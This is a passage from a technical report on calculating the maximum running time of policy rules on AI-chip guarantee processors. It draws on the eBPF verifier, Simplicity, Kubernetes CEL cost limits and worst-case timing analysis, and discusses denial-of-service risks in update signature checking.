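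A more ambitious project would spare the verifier from walking loops pass by pass. Eduard Zingerman, a kernel developer, said in a conference abstract, *Loops handling by BPF verifier and what should we do about it?* (2025), that the verifier still had trouble with loops. At a kernel summit the following year, Zingerman (2026), in *SCEV-based Loop Analysis for the BPF Verifier*, presented a prototype based on scalar evolution, a technique from compilers. It looks for values that change by a fixed amount on each pass. If a counter starts at i₀ and grows by s, its value after k passes is

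iₖ = i₀ + s·k

If i starts at i₀ and grows by s on each pass, a loop that continues while i is less than N ends after (N − i₀)/s passes, rounded up. For a loop that counts from 0 to 1,000, the verifier can assume from the start that i might have any value the loop will give it, and check the loop body once for all of those values. When it returns to the top of the loop, the new range of i falls within the range it has already checked, so it can stop after two visits instead of the thousand it used to need.

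The method works poorly when another value in the loop changes irregularly. The verifier then has a wide range for i, so on every pass it can't tell whether the loop continues or ends. A thousand passes produce a thousand possible endings, each with a different value of the irregular variable, and the verifier has to follow them all. Zingerman's current solution uses the calculated number of passes to allow only the last ending. This avoids the extra paths, but the verifier again has to go through the loop pass by pass.

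Zingerman tested the prototype on 6,705 programs. The verifier had previously explored more than 10,000 instructions for 382 of them. With the prototype, it explored less than half as many for 89 of those 382 and at least 10% fewer for another 54. But 38 programs that used to load no longer did. For four versions of one program, the number of explored instructions rose from a range of 12,000 to 27,000 to a range of 144,000 to 166,000. Zingerman presented these results as preliminary and plans to combine the method with a wider modernisation of the verifier by Alexei Starovoitov, one of eBPF's maintainers.

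Such regressions would matter on an AI chip, where a firmware update might include a new verifier. If the new verifier rejected the installed policy, the accelerator could have no valid policy until somebody rewrote it.

Scalar evolution would also weaken the connection between the million-instruction limit and running time. At present, every iteration of a simple loop counts toward the limit. With the new analysis, the verifier could accept a loop that counts to a trillion after visiting it only twice, and the loop would then run for 17 minutes at a nanosecond per iteration. The analysis also calculates the maximum number of iterations, which a policy engine could compare with a time budget, but Zingerman's prototype uses that number only to make verification easier.

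### Loop helpers

eBPF programs can't do much by themselves. To look something up in a table, print a message or read the clock, they call functions that are built into the kernel, known as helpers. The verifier checks that a program passes suitable arguments to a helper, but it doesn't examine the helper's code or count its instructions.

Some helpers run loops, including `bpf_loop`, which the kernel has offered since version 5.17. The program supplies a function and a number of passes, and the helper calls the function that many times. The verifier doesn't have to step through each pass, because the helper always stops at the requested number. *Add bpf_loop helper*, the patch series that introduced it, reports that replacing ordinary loops with the helper in two test programs cut the number of instructions to verify by about 99%.

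Each call is limited to 2²³ (8,388,608) passes, according to the documentation in the Linux kernel source. A kernel change by Nakryiko (2023) applies the same limit to numeric iterators, a newer form of loop in which the program repeatedly calls a kernel function to get the next number. The verifier accepts these loops once another pass would add nothing new to its analysis, and it relies on the function to run out of numbers eventually.

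The limit applies to each call separately, so it offers little protection when one loop runs inside another. If d loops are nested, with n₁, n₂, …, n_d passes, and each innermost pass takes time c, the running time is roughly

T ≈ c × n₁ × n₂ × … × n_d

In *When BPF programs need to die*, Sahu and Williams give an example of a nested loop with 1,000 outer passes, each containing 100,000 inner passes that run a single print command. It ran for about two minutes, or about 1.2 µs per inner pass. The table below shows the running time when every loop makes the maximum number of passes, both at 1.2 µs per innermost pass and at a much faster 1 ns.

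| Nested loops | Innermost passes | At 1 ns per pass | At 1.2 µs per pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.4 million | 8.4 ms | 10 seconds |
| 2 | 7.0 × 10¹³ | 20 hours | 2.7 years |
| 3 | 5.9 × 10²⁰ | 19,000 years | 22 million years |

Jia, Sahu and colleagues (2023), in *Kernel extension verification is untenable*, tested this on a real kernel. They nested calls to `bpf_loop` around random reads and writes to a table and let the program run for 800 seconds. The program held a lock throughout that marks shared data as still being read, so the kernel couldn't discard old copies and reported a stall. The researchers could make the program run for as long as they wanted by changing the number of loop iterations. They calculated that with deeper nesting and tail calls, a program that passes the verifier could run for millions of years.

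All of these programs terminate, so the verifier is correct in that narrow sense. Kernel developers and users had come to assume that a verified program would also be quick. That assumption was reasonable when programs had at most 4,096 instructions and no loops, but it no longer holds now that programs can use loop helpers.

eBPF's developers know that a program can pass the verifier and still run too long. In February 2025, Juntong Deng posted a program to the kernel mailing list that nests two numeric iterators of 100,000 passes each and runs whenever the processor switches between tasks. At 1.2 µs per pass, each switch would take more than three hours. Deng wrote that the program passes the verifier and can freeze a computer. Starovoitov (2025) replied in *Rethinking BPF safety, BPF open-coded iterators, and possible improvements* that the long running time of malicious programs was "a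 known issue" and that patches were in progress. Alden (2025), in *A possible path for cancelable BPF programs*, reports on Deng's own proposal for interrupting a running program.

Starovoitov also pointed out that Linux by default doesn't let unprivileged users load eBPF programs. That restriction is a sensible defence on a server, where the administrator has many other ways to crash the machine. It would protect an AI chip less well, because an authorised party might deliberately write a slow rule.

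Removing a slow program doesn't stop a run that has already started. Sahu attached a program to a system call, an application's request to the kernel. The program filled a table with random entries and read the number of entries from the application's memory, so that number couldn't be known at load time. The rate of system calls fell to zero and didn't recover when Sahu uninstalled the program, because this only prevented new runs. A version limited to 1,000 entries slowed the system to about 900 calls a second, but the system recovered almost immediately after Sahu removed it.

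### Estimating how long a program will run

Sahu's thesis proposes a way to predict running times at load time. The verifier already visits every path, so it can add up the time along each one, given the helpers' running times. Sahu measured 31 helpers, calling each 1,000 times on ten occasions, and recorded the shortest and longest times. As the verifier explores a path, the estimator adds each called helper's shortest and longest times to two separate totals. For `bpf_loop`, it multiplies the repeated function's time by the number of passes. It then reports the lowest and highest totals over all paths.

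The estimator is good at finding slow paths that tests would miss. Sahu wrote a program that draws a 32-bit random number and usually prints one message. If the number is 10 or lower, which happens about once in 390 million runs, it runs two nested loops, and the inner loop's body executes a million times. The estimator put the program's running time between 115 ns and 180 ms. When Sahu forced the program to take the rare path, it took 125 ms.

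This works out at 125 ns per pass through the innermost loop, about a tenth of the 1.2 µs in the example by Sahu and Williams, although both programs call the same print helper. The details given are not enough to explain the difference, but it suggests that a helper's running time measured in one setting may be a very poor estimate for another.

Sahu also ran the estimator on 13 sample programs from the Linux source code. The measured time always fell within the predicted range, but the ranges were wide. One program was predicted to take 48 to 4,028 ns and took 88 ns. An operator with a 1 µs limit would have rejected it, even though it normally runs in less than a tenth of that time.

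The width comes mainly from the helpers. Some take longer when they have more data to copy, and the longest run can take up to about 900 times as long as the shortest. Others have to wait for locks. The slowest case Sahu measured was a lock helper that took about 50 µs when two processors competed for the same lock.

The upper figure isn't a guaranteed maximum either, because Sahu tried only a selection of arguments and levels of competition, and acknowledges that the true worst case could be higher. Some measurements were 100 to 400 times longer than the other worst cases. Sahu left these out, suspecting that bursts of network or timer interrupts had caused them. That may be reasonable for comparing helpers, but interrupts can still make a program late. When the number of passes is known only at run time, as in the table-filling experiment, the estimator can't give a useful upper figure.

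### What a policy engine's helpers would cost

A policy engine on an AI chip would need helpers for much of its work. A rule that traces receipts has to check their signatures, most naturally by calling a trusted routine or a dedicated circuit. Helpers would also read the accelerator's memory and request information from another device. A verifier like the one in Linux would count the few instructions needed to call a helper, but not the work the helper does once called.

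Suppose a rule checks up to 10,000 receipts, using ten ordinary instructions and one signature check for each. The verifier would explore about 100,000 instructions, a tenth of the Linux limit. At 1 GHz and one instruction per cycle, those instructions would take 0.1 ms in total. If each signature check takes 0.1 ms, the 10,000 checks would take one second, so almost all of the running time would come from work that the verifier didn't count.

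Each helper therefore needs its own maximum time. Checking a signature takes a predictable time if the engine limits the length of the signed data and no other task is using the circuit. Reading memory is harder to predict because the accelerator uses the same memory, so a busy workload could slow the policy down. Reserving part of the memory's bandwidth for the policy engine would make reads more predictable but leave less for the workload.

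A remote look-up would need a time-out, after which the helper returns a "no answer" result. The verifier could then make sure that the policy handles this result. Linux already does something similar for table look-ups, which may find nothing. The verifier rejects a program that uses the result without first checking that there is one.

Loop helpers would need a different kind of limit, because Linux allows up to 2²³ passes per call and each level of nesting multiplies the total. A policy engine could omit these helpers, or limit the total number of passes across all loops in an evaluation. A limit of one million passes would allow loops of up to 1,000 passes each when nested two deep, or 100 passes each when nested three deep.

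All of this is easier with few helpers. Linux 5.18 had 249, and Jia and colleagues found that about 50 more were being added every two years. They also traced which other kernel functions each helper can call. One helper, which returns the current process's ID, calls none, but more than half can call at least 30, and about a third can call at least 500. It would be very difficult to work out a reliable maximum time for that much code. In a search of kernel changes from 2021 and 2022, they also found 18 security-related bugs in helpers and 22 in the verifier.

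Jia and colleagues attribute this growth to the restrictions on eBPF programs. When developers needed something the verifier wouldn't accept, they often added a helper for it. A chip whose policies have to serve purposes nobody has thought of yet would probably face the same pressure to add helpers. Its manufacturer could start with a dozen measured helpers, but every later addition would need a new maximum time, and a helper built as a circuit could not be added to chips already in use.

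## Computing a policy's maximum cost before it runs

The eBPF verifier can show that a program ends, but not how long it may take. A policy engine that must return each verdict within 10 µs needs a maximum running time for every rule, to check against that limit before installing the rule. For code without loops, this maximum is quick to calculate.

### The most expensive path

An analyser first divides the program into blocks, stretches of instructions that always run from beginning to end, and records which blocks can follow which. This map is called the control-flow graph. If block b takes at most c(b) cycles, the longest possible time from the start of b to the end of the program is

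W(b) = c(b) + the largest W(s) among the blocks s that can follow b

The analyser starts with the last block and works backwards, calculating W once for each block. The value for the first block is the limit for the whole program.

The rule below decides whether data may leave an accelerator. The numbers are assumed counts of processor cycles, and each of the five tests takes another 10 cycles.

```
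rule check_transfer(t):
    if t.outside:      look up t.destination in allow_list   # 900
    else:              read the local job number             # 100
    if t.size > 1 MB:  add t.size to the tally               # 300
    if t.encrypted:    check the key number                  # 200
    else:              write a log entry                     # 400
    if not t.outside:  look up the job in job_table          # 700
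    if tally > limit:  return DENY                           # 10
    else:              return ALLOW                          # 10
```

| Starting from | Test + costlier branch + rest of the rule | Maximum cycles |
|---|---|---|
| Tally test | 10 + 10 | 20 |
| Second test of `t.outside` | 10 + 700 + 20 | 730 |
| Encryption test | 10 + 400 + 730 | 1,140 |
| Size test | 10 + 300 + 1,140 | 1,450 |
| First test of `t.outside` | 10 + 900 + 1,450 | 2,360 |

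At 1 GHz, the rule takes at most 2.36 µs. Its five two-way tests give 32 combinations of branches, but calculating this maximum took only five steps, and a sixth test would add one more step. The eBPF verifier could not finish checking a chain of eighteen branches because it also tracks the program's values, which it must do to rule out invalid memory accesses.

Ignoring the values makes the limit too high. A transfer is either outside or local, so no run performs both the 900-cycle and the 700-cycle look-up. The slowest real run takes 1,660 cycles, and the calculated limit is 42% above that. An engine with a 2 µs budget would reject this rule even though it always finishes in time. The analyser could fix this by calculating the limit twice, once for each value of `t.outside`, but every further fact it handles this way can double the work.

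Now suppose the allow-list look-up is a loop that compares the destination with one entry at a time. If the set-up takes 20 cycles, each pass takes 12 and the table holds at most 1,000 entries, the loop takes at most

20 + 12 × 1,000 = 12,020 cycles

Replacing the 900-cycle look-up with this loop raises the limit for the whole rule to 13,480 cycles. With only 50 entries in the table, the slowest real run would be a local transfer that takes 1,560 cycles, about 12% of the limit. In return, an authorised party can add entries up to the maximum without anyone having to analyse the rule again.

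The calculation multiplies the costs of nested loops and adds a function's cost for each call, so it would have caught the earlier eBPF example in which the verifier explored fewer than a million instructions of a program that executes 20 billion. The same method can limit data traffic if c(b) stands for the bytes a block reads and writes.

### Languages built for cost analysis

This calculation only works if the analyser can find the maximum number of times each loop can run. Some languages guarantee that it can. Bitcoin's scripting language, for example, has no loops. *Simplicity* (O'Connor, 2017) describes how Bitcoin counts the signature checks in a script before running it, because these require the most computation, and rejects the script if there are too many. A policy engine could begin with the same simple count.

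Simplicity, the language that O'Connor proposes, can express much more than Bitcoin's but still allows cost limits in advance. Its core has nine basic operations, such as pairing two values or choosing between two expressions. It has no loops or recursion, and every type has a finite number of possible values. O'Connor defines costs using the Bit Machine, an imaginary computer with ten instructions. When a program makes a choice, its memory limit is the larger of the limits for the two options. When expression t runs on the result of expression s, the extra memory they need is at most

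M(s, then t) = size of the result of s + the larger of M(s) and M(t)

The formula uses the larger value instead of the sum because t can reuse the working space s has released. O'Connor used Coq, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to prove that no run exceeds the resulting limit.

Analysing a program can be much faster than running it, because the analyser calculates a limit for each distinct expression once and reuses it wherever that expression appears. For example, O'Connor's version of the main step of SHA-256, a standard cryptographic function, has 3,274,442 operations when written out in full but only 1,130 distinct expressions.

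Programmers can repeat a step in Simplicity by doubling. They define an expression that applies the step twice, then one that applies that expression twice, and so on, so 14 doublings give 16,384 repetitions. In principle, the language can express any function with finitely many inputs and outputs. O'Connor's proof of this uses a table that lists the output for every input. For the SHA-256 step, that table would take up 2⁷⁷⁶ bits, so people writing practical rules have to find a more compact form.

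Running a long program one basic operation at a time would be slow, so Simplicity replaces familiar expressions, such as signature checks, with fast built-in code called jets. IOG's *Simplicity and Michelson* objects that the Bit Machine's cost model has limited use because it ignores this speed-up, which can be several orders of magnitude. Limits calculated without the speed-up would be correct but far too high. O'Connor expected to offer discounts for jets, and Bitcoin Wiki's *Simplicity* describes a fixed charge for each one. The calculated limit then depends on someone setting those charges correctly, as it would with eBPF's helpers. The Simplicity project says the language has been live since July 2025 on Liquid, a network linked to Bitcoin, and that users know a contract's cost before they put money into it.

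Clarity, the contract language of the Stacks blockchain, allows loops only over lists. Each list's type includes a maximum length, so the analyser can multiply that length by the cost of processing one item, as it did for the allow-list. Clarity tracks five costs separately: computation, number of reads, bytes read, number of writes and bytes written. A policy engine could separate its costs in a similar way, since a rule that computes very little can still take a lot of memory bandwidth from the accelerator.

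Other languages guarantee that a program will end, but that guarantee alone doesn't limit how long the program runs. BeePL is a language for eBPF programs whose type system, the rules by which a compiler checks how a program uses its data, allows only loops with a bounded number of passes. Priya, Besson and colleagues (2025) prove in *BeePL* that every program that passes the type check ends. Their comparison of languages also lists stack use, the memory for function calls and local variables, as something BeePL does not check in advance.

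Priya and colleagues extended CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked proof of correctness, to produce eBPF code. The proof covers what the compiled program computes, not how long it takes. BeePL's compiler also adds instructions for safety checks, such as a test for zero before a division. A policy engine should therefore calculate the cost from the compiled code. Some research languages go further than BeePL by stating in a function's type how its running time grows with input size, and their compilers preserve that limit in the compiled code. Programmers usually have to add annotations for this.

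### Cost limits in Kubernetes

Kubernetes, which runs software across clusters of computers, is probably the best working example of a policy system that enforces a cost limit at load time. Its API server handles every request to create or change something in the cluster. Users can define new kinds of object and attach rules to them, written in the Common Expression Language (CEL). For example, the rule `self.replicas <= self.maxReplicas` keeps the number of copies of a program from exceeding a maximum. According to Google Open Source Blog's *Kubernetes CRD Validation Using CEL* (2023), Kubernetes has enabled these rules by default since version 1.25, and they are now in wide use.

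A CEL program is a single expression that returns a single value. It can apply a test to every element of a list, but it can't loop freely. The Kubernetes documentation assigns each operation a number of cost units. A comparison costs 1, and writing out a list costs at least 40. A text-pattern search costs roughly the length of the pattern times the length of the text. The same expression with the same data always has the same cost on any machine.

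When a user submits a rule, the API server calculates its maximum cost and rejects the rule if that is too high. The server also tracks the actual cost while evaluating the rule and stops if it passes a second limit. *Writing CEL Validation Rules*, from the documentation of the software-deployment tool GitOps Promoter, gives the limits applied at submission, and Kubernetes' *package cel* (2025) gives those applied during evaluation.

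| When it applies | What it covers | Cost units | Approximate time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load time | One rule | 10,000,000 | 1 s |
| Load time | All rules for one kind of object | 100,000,000 | 10 s |
| Run time | One evaluation of an expression | 1,000,000 | 0.1 s |
| Run time | All rules for one object | 10,000,000 | 1 s |

The source code gives only the run-time durations, and the other two assume the same rate. A cost unit is about 100 ns, more than twice the 41 ns that a guarantee processor would have to handle a whole network message. But a delay of one second would be acceptable when a job starts or at a checkpoint.

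To estimate the cost of checking a list, the API server needs a limit on the list's length. Kubernetes' *KEP-2876* (2021), the design proposal for these rules, considers making authors state a maximum for every list, but finds that this is often unnecessary. The API server accepts requests of up to 3 MB, and the smallest list element takes up two bytes, so no list can have more than about 1.57 million elements. Going through a list of that length took 400 ms in the designers' tests, and they allowed five times as long for safety. If each element takes up 100 bytes, the list can have only about 30,000 elements, and going through it took 7 ms.

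The Kubernetes API server can therefore accept a test that needs little computation on a list of unknown length, but a rule that compares every element with every other needs a stated maximum length. Some simple rules also need one. For example, the server rejects a rule in the Kubernetes documentation that searches for a phrase in each string of a list, because its estimated cost exceeds the budget by a factor of more than 100. It accepts the same rule once the author limits the list to 25 strings of at most 10 characters each. The manufacturer of an AI chip could similarly help rule authors by setting a maximum size for every table and log that a rule can read.

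### Estimates that were too high or too low

GitOps Promoter publishes the estimated costs of all its rules. One rule, which checks that a field contains a valid web address, costs 3 units for a single field but 3,145,728 units inside a list with no stated maximum length. The larger figure is 3 units for each of the 1,048,576 three-byte elements that fit in a 3 MB request.

One kind of object applies this rule to 23 such fields, for a total of about 72 million units, or 72% of the load-time limit. But each of the 23 estimates assumes that its list takes up the entire request. The lists have to share the 3 MB, so the true maximum is at most about a twenty-third of the total. Kubernetes similarly overestimates the cost of checking nested lists. It accepts a rule that every number in a list must equal 5, but rejects the same rule for a list of lists, even though the nested version can't fit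 any more numbers into a request. This is because the estimate assumes the largest possible number of inner lists and the largest possible size for each.

Other overestimates came from bugs. The pull request *Fixes CEL estimated cost to propagate result sizes correctly* (2023) corrected a calculation that assumed a function's result had the largest possible size, which led Kubernetes to reject valid rules. Red Hat's *High estimated costs for resource quantity in CEL expressions* describes a rule that a requested quantity must be greater than zero. Kubernetes rejected the rule because its estimated cost was too high, even when the author had limited the field's length, because the estimator ignored that limit for fields that can hold either a number or text. Developers have fixed this bug too. In the conference talk *Exceeded Your Validation Cost Budget*, Speed (2024) warns that rules can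 easily exceed the budget and that it can be hard to see how to reduce their cost.

Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates. A CEL rule can ask the API server whether a user has permission to do something, and the designers set the cost of each such check at 350,000 units so that an expression could make at most two. cici37 (2024) reported in *ValidatingAdmissionPolicy* that one part of Kubernetes had never been connected to the list of costs, so it counted each check as the default 1 unit and allowed a practically unlimited number of them. A developer discovered this when a policy with 29 checks, which should have exceeded even the overall budget, passed a test. The existing cost tests had missed the bug because they connected the list themselves.

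By then the feature was officially stable, and correcting the cost estimate could have broken policies that people were already using. The maintainers discussed exempting old policies or letting administrators opt out temporarily. On AI chips, correcting a cost estimate could likewise make installed rules exceed their limits. The manufacturer would have to either leave the error in place or risk many accelerators losing a working policy at once.

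The load-time limits also allow rules that can exceed the run-time budget. The estimates for all the rules on one kind of object can total up to 100 million units, but the run-time budget for one object is 10 million. According to the Google Open Source Blog, rules rarely reach the run-time limit, though a very large list can trigger it. Kubernetes can then return an error for that one request. But a chip that stops its accelerator when a check fails would need a load-time limit no higher than the run-time budget, which would reject more rules that are fast in practice.

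### From instructions to time on a real processor

Cost units don't give an exact time. Engineers who build control systems for aircraft and cars need to know a program's worst-case execution time on a particular processor, and they have developed tools to calculate an upper limit for it.

Such a tool starts from the compiled program. It reconstructs the control-flow graph, finds a maximum for each loop or asks the programmer for one, and calculates how long each block can take on the processor. It then looks for the most expensive path, often by solving an optimisation problem. If x_b is the number of times block b runs, the tool maximises

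c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + … + c_n x_n

subject to rules about the possible paths. The program has to enter a block as often as it leaves it, and a loop can't exceed its maximum number of passes. Engineers can add other facts, for instance that `check_transfer` performs at most one of its two look-ups. This extra rule lowers the limit from 2,360 cycles to the correct 1,660.

The time for each block is harder to determine. Processors keep recently used data in a cache, a small, fast memory, and accessing data that isn't there takes much longer. The tool simulates the possible contents of the cache and marks each access as a certain hit, a certain miss or unknown. For unknown accesses, it normally has to allow for a miss.

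Suppose each pass of the allow-list loop reads one table entry, which takes 2 cycles from the cache and 100 from main memory. The earlier figure of 12 cycles per pass is for a cache hit. If the tool must assume that every pass misses, the loop's limit rises from 12,020 to 110,020 cycles. If it can show that each miss loads four neighbouring entries and that they stay in the cache until the loop reaches them, at most 250 passes miss, and the limit falls to 36,520 cycles.

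A processor also works on several instructions at once, so the time for one block depends on what ran before it. On processors that reorder instructions, a cache hit can make the whole program slower than a miss would, because it changes the order in which later instructions run. The tool therefore has to track many possible processor states instead of assuming the slowest outcome at each step. This makes the analysis slower and often makes the limit looser.

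Sharing hardware raises the limit further. If the guarantee processor shares a cache with the accelerator, the workload can push out the policy's data at any time, so the tool can assume almost no cache hits. If they share main memory, the policy may have to wait for the accelerator's requests. With eight devices taking turns, each for up to 50 ns, a request waits at most 350 ns, and 1,000 requests wait up to 0.35 ms in total. If the accelerator always goes first, the wait has no limit. Giving the guarantee processor its own small memory for rules and tables would therefore help a great deal, even if it still has to read some data from the accelerator.

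Some research processors sacrifice speed to make timing easier to predict. Stephen Edwards and Edward Lee proposed precision-timed processors in 2007. Designs based on this idea switch between several programs in a fixed order, one instruction at a time, so the programs don't affect each other's timing. With four programs taking turns, each gets only one cycle in four, even if the other three have nothing to do. These designs also replace caches with memory that the program manages. Patmos, a processor from the Technical University of Denmark, loads whole functions into its instruction cache, so an instruction can be missing from the cache only when the program calls a function or returns from one.

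A policy engine might not lose much throughput this way, because it could use the four turns to check four messages at once, although each check would take longer. Petrie and Aarne's plan to have the guarantee processor recheck the accelerator's calculations needs a fast parallel processor, so the loss would matter more there. A designer could run the rules on a small, predictable core next to the fast one.

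### Pipelines with a fixed number of stages

Network switches avoid most of this analysis by limiting what a program can do. Engineers program some of them in P4, a language for processing packets. The hardware first reads fields such as the destination from the packet's header, then sends the packet through a pipeline of stages. Each stage looks up some of these fields in a table and performs a small action, such as changing a field, adding to a counter or dropping the packet. The first generation of Tofino, a programmable switch chip, has 12 stages.

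When one step needs another's result, the compiler has to put the dependent step in a later stage. Independent steps can share a stage. The compiler rejects any program that needs more stages or table memory than the chip has. Any program that fits can process packets at the full speed of the hardware, because every packet spends a fixed time in each stage and a new packet can enter on every clock cycle.

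A simple interlock rule might fit easily. It could look up a message's destination in an allow-list, add the message's size to a tally, compare the tally with a limit and return a verdict, in about four dependent steps. If each of 20 stages took 10 cycles at 1 GHz, the pipeline would delay every message by 200 ns but could still accept a new one every nanosecond. At 800 Gb/s, 4,096-byte messages arrive every 41 ns. Messages of 64 bytes would arrive every 0.64 ns, so the chip would need a second pipeline to keep up.

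The drawback is that the language is very restricted. A stage has time for only one small update to a counter before the next packet arrives, and the program usually can't read past a packet's header. A rule that follows a chain of receipts would need at least one stage per receipt. The switch can send a packet through the pipeline again to gain more steps, but that packet then takes the place of a new one. If every packet went through twice, the switch could handle only half as many.

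Authorised parties could still update such a policy engine often. Operators can change the entries in a P4 table while the switch is running, so adding a destination to an allow-list wouldn't affect the timing or require a new analysis. A rule with a different structure would need a new program that fits in the chip's fixed number of stages.

### Which chip policies have a useful limit

The maximum cost of many flexHEG-style rules is easy to calculate. The estimates below assume a single 1 GHz processor that executes one instruction per cycle, and 0.1 ms per signature check.

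| Check | What needs a maximum | Estimated maximum time |
|---|---|---|
| Compare a licence's expiry date with the clock | Nothing | Tens of nanoseconds |
| Search an allow-list entry by entry | Table size: 1,000 entries | 12 µs |
| Compare two operation tallies | Number of data sources: 1 million | 10 ms |
| Verify a chain of signed receipts | Length of the chain: 10,000 | 1 second |
| Follow data through an hour's log | Number of entries: 3.6 billion | 36 seconds to 6 minutes |
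| Compare every pair of entries in that log | Number of entries: 3.6 billion | About 200 years |

Thresholds, allow-lists and running tallies suit this approach because they use a fixed number of steps or tables with a maximum size. Their limits are also fairly tight if the tables are usually nearly full. Thresholds and allow-lists could run in a fixed pipeline with a table that searches all its entries at once, but a processor would have to compare the tallies. Receipts are practical only for checks that can wait.

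Petrie and Aarne also suggest using a language model to read logs, and the amount of computation this requires is fairly predictable. A typical model performs roughly two operations per parameter for each token, or piece of text. A model with a billion parameters would therefore need about 2 × 10¹³ operations for 10,000 tokens, plus some further work whose maximum can also be calculated. A guarantee processor with 0.5% of the power of a 10¹⁵-operations-per-second accelerator would take about four seconds to perform those 2 × 10¹³ operations if it ran at full efficiency. To bound the total, the engine would have to limit how much text the model reads and writes, though the model's verdict could still be unreliable.

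General analysis of a compute graph, the log of all operations in a job, is hard to fit within a fixed time limit. To check whether a forbidden dataset influenced a model, a rule could start from the dataset and follow every operation that used its data, visiting each log entry at most once. At ten cycles per entry, searching an hour's log would take 36 seconds, which is the entire allowance for an hourly checkpoint if checks may use 1% of the time. But the next entry could be anywhere in memory, and at 100 ns per access the search would take six minutes. More complicated checks, such as whether the graph contains a particular pattern of operations, can take far longer. In a general-purpose language, an author could also write a search for which the analyser can't find a limit, and the engine would have to reject it.

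The accelerator's owner could do some of this work on another computer and send the guarantee processor only the evidence. To prove that a result came from an approved dataset, the owner could submit the chain of operations that connects them, and the rule would check each link. Checking 1,000 links takes little computation, and the maximum amount is known. Showing that a forbidden dataset had no influence on the result is harder. A single missing link could hide a connection, so the rule would still have to search the entire log.

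## The cost of loading and checking a new policy

Calculating a rule's maximum resource use before installation also takes time. If a malformed update can keep the policy engine busy for an hour, the engine is open to the same kind of attack that the calculation was meant to prevent. The danger is greatest when one processor both loads new policies and runs the accelerator's checks, because a slow load then delays verdicts.

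### From receipt to activation

In Petrie and Aarne's design, the guarantee processor accepts an update only if at least k of n named parties have signed it, so that no single party can impose excessive restrictions. Replacing the whole system could require a supermajority, and changing a parameter within a set range could require fewer signatures. The third volume of the flexHEG report, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), also considers updates that expire, which would probably require chips to load new ones regularly.

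Petrie and Aarne give pseudocode for hashing an update and checking its signatures. A complete loading procedure would need several more stages:

| Stage | What the device does | How the time grows |
|---|---|---|
| Receipt | Stores the file | In proportion to the file's size |
| Hashing | Computes a short fingerprint of the file | In proportion to the file's size |
| Signature checks | Tests signatures on the fingerprint | In proportion to the number of signatures tried |
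| Parsing | Turns the file into instructions and tables | In proportion to size for a simple format, far faster for a compressed one |
| Verification | Looks for a limit on the rule's cost | In proportion to length if it visits each block once; up to double with every branch if it follows every path |
| Rewriting | Removes useless instructions and translates the rest | In proportion to length, or to its square |
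| Activation | Replaces the old policy | Constant, plus the time to copy any tallies |

A cap on file size limits the work of receiving and hashing a policy, provided the device applies it before storing the file. If hashing takes 10 cycles per byte at 1 GHz, hashing a 10 MB update takes 0.1 seconds. The cap also has to apply to the file's size after decompression, because a few kilobytes of compressed data can expand to gigabytes. A chip could avoid that problem by rejecting compressed policies.

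Petrie and Aarne's pseudocode hashes the update before checking any signatures, so anyone who can deliver a file can make the device hash it. The sender could instead supply the hash with the file, and the device would check the signatures on that hash before hashing the file and comparing the two. Someone without signing keys could then get past the signature check only by attaching an old, validly signed hash to a different file, which would make the device waste one hash computation.

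Before activating a new policy, the device has to wait for any check still running under the old one, so a check that never ends would block the update. If loading fails, the device can keep the old policy, unless that policy has expired. Petrie and Aarne discuss a minimal fallback ruleset that nobody can revoke, but they warn that nobody could patch a security flaw in it without the users' cooperation. The same would be true of a fallback rule that runs too long, so the manufacturer would have to establish each rule's maximum running time before selling the chip.

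### Repeated signatures

In condensed form, Petrie and Aarne's signature check works like this:

```
for each (signer, signature) in the list:
    skip the entry if signer is not authorised
    skip the entry if signer is in valid_signers
    if the signature is valid:
        add signer to valid_signers
        if valid_signers has k names, accept the update
reject the update
```

The second test keeps one party from counting twice, but the code adds a signer to `valid_signers` only after finding a valid signature. If every entry in the list names the same authorised party and carries a bad signature, the code skips none of them and performs a public-key check for each.

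The device then correctly rejects the update, but this can take a long time. If a name takes up 16 bytes and a signature 64, a 100 MB list holds 1.25 million entries. At 0.1 ms per check, the device needs about two minutes to check them all. The attacker needs only the name of an authorised party, not a signing key. Petrie and Aarne recommend signatures that can withstand quantum computers, which are larger. With signatures of 2,420 bytes, the smallest size in the US standard ML-DSA, the same list holds about 41,000 entries and takes about four seconds to check at the same speed.

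This point comes from reading pseudocode that Petrie and Aarne wrote to illustrate approval by several parties, so it doesn't show a flaw in any product. Engineers building a real update system from it might well limit the list anyway.

Two small changes limit the work. The device can refuse any list with more than n entries before it checks a single signature. It can also record each signer as tried before checking the signature, so that each one gets only one attempt. If a public-key check takes at most t, the signature checks then take at most

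n × t

With ten authorised parties, that is 1 ms. Either change alone limits the number of public-key checks to n. The one-attempt rule is still useful if the designer wants to allow longer lists, for example so that one file can serve chips with different approvers. Since Petrie and Aarne let an update change who may approve later updates, the device would also need a permanent maximum for n.

Under the one-attempt rule, someone who can alter the file on its way to the device could insert a bad signature ahead of a party's real one, and the device would ignore the real one. But that person could just as easily delete the real signature, so the rule gives an attacker little extra power.

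DNSSEC adds signatures to the Domain Name System, which translates internet names into addresses. To keep one faulty key from making a site unreachable, its standards called for the servers that look up names to try every matching key with every signature. With m keys and n signatures, that can mean m × n checks. The servers match keys to signatures by a 16-bit tag, and an attacker can create many keys with the same tag.

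Heftrig, Schulmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Harder You Try, The Harder You Fail*, showed that a single response could trigger more than 500,000 signature checks. One widely used program executed about two million times as many instructions as for a normal request. Depending on the software, one response stalled a server for between 170 seconds and 16 hours. The requirement to try every key dated from 1999, but nobody had previously turned it into a practical attack. Heftrig and colleagues think patches can greatly reduce the problem but not fully remove it, because legitimate sites sometimes need to send several keys. Checking is easier on a chip because the permitted signers are known in advance.

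### A verifier that never finished

Only a file with k valid signatures gets past the signature stage to the rest of the loading code. This excludes most attackers, but the approving parties could still sign, perhaps without noticing, a file that makes the verifier hang.

*The HamsterWheel*, by the security company CertiK, describes a bug that could make a verifier run forever on an input of about 100 bytes. CertiK found the bug in April 2023 in Sui, a blockchain whose servers verify each new program before publishing it. To analyse a loop, the verifier works through the loop body, merges its findings at the end with those from the start, and repeats this until the merged result stops changing.

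One of Sui's verification passes labelled each variable "fresh" if it held a fresh identifier and "other" if it didn't. Suppose a variable is "other" at the start of a loop and "fresh" at the end. The merged label is "other", the same as before, so the analysis should stop. But the code compared the old label with the incoming one instead of the merged one. These differed every time, so the code kept reanalysing the loop and never finished.

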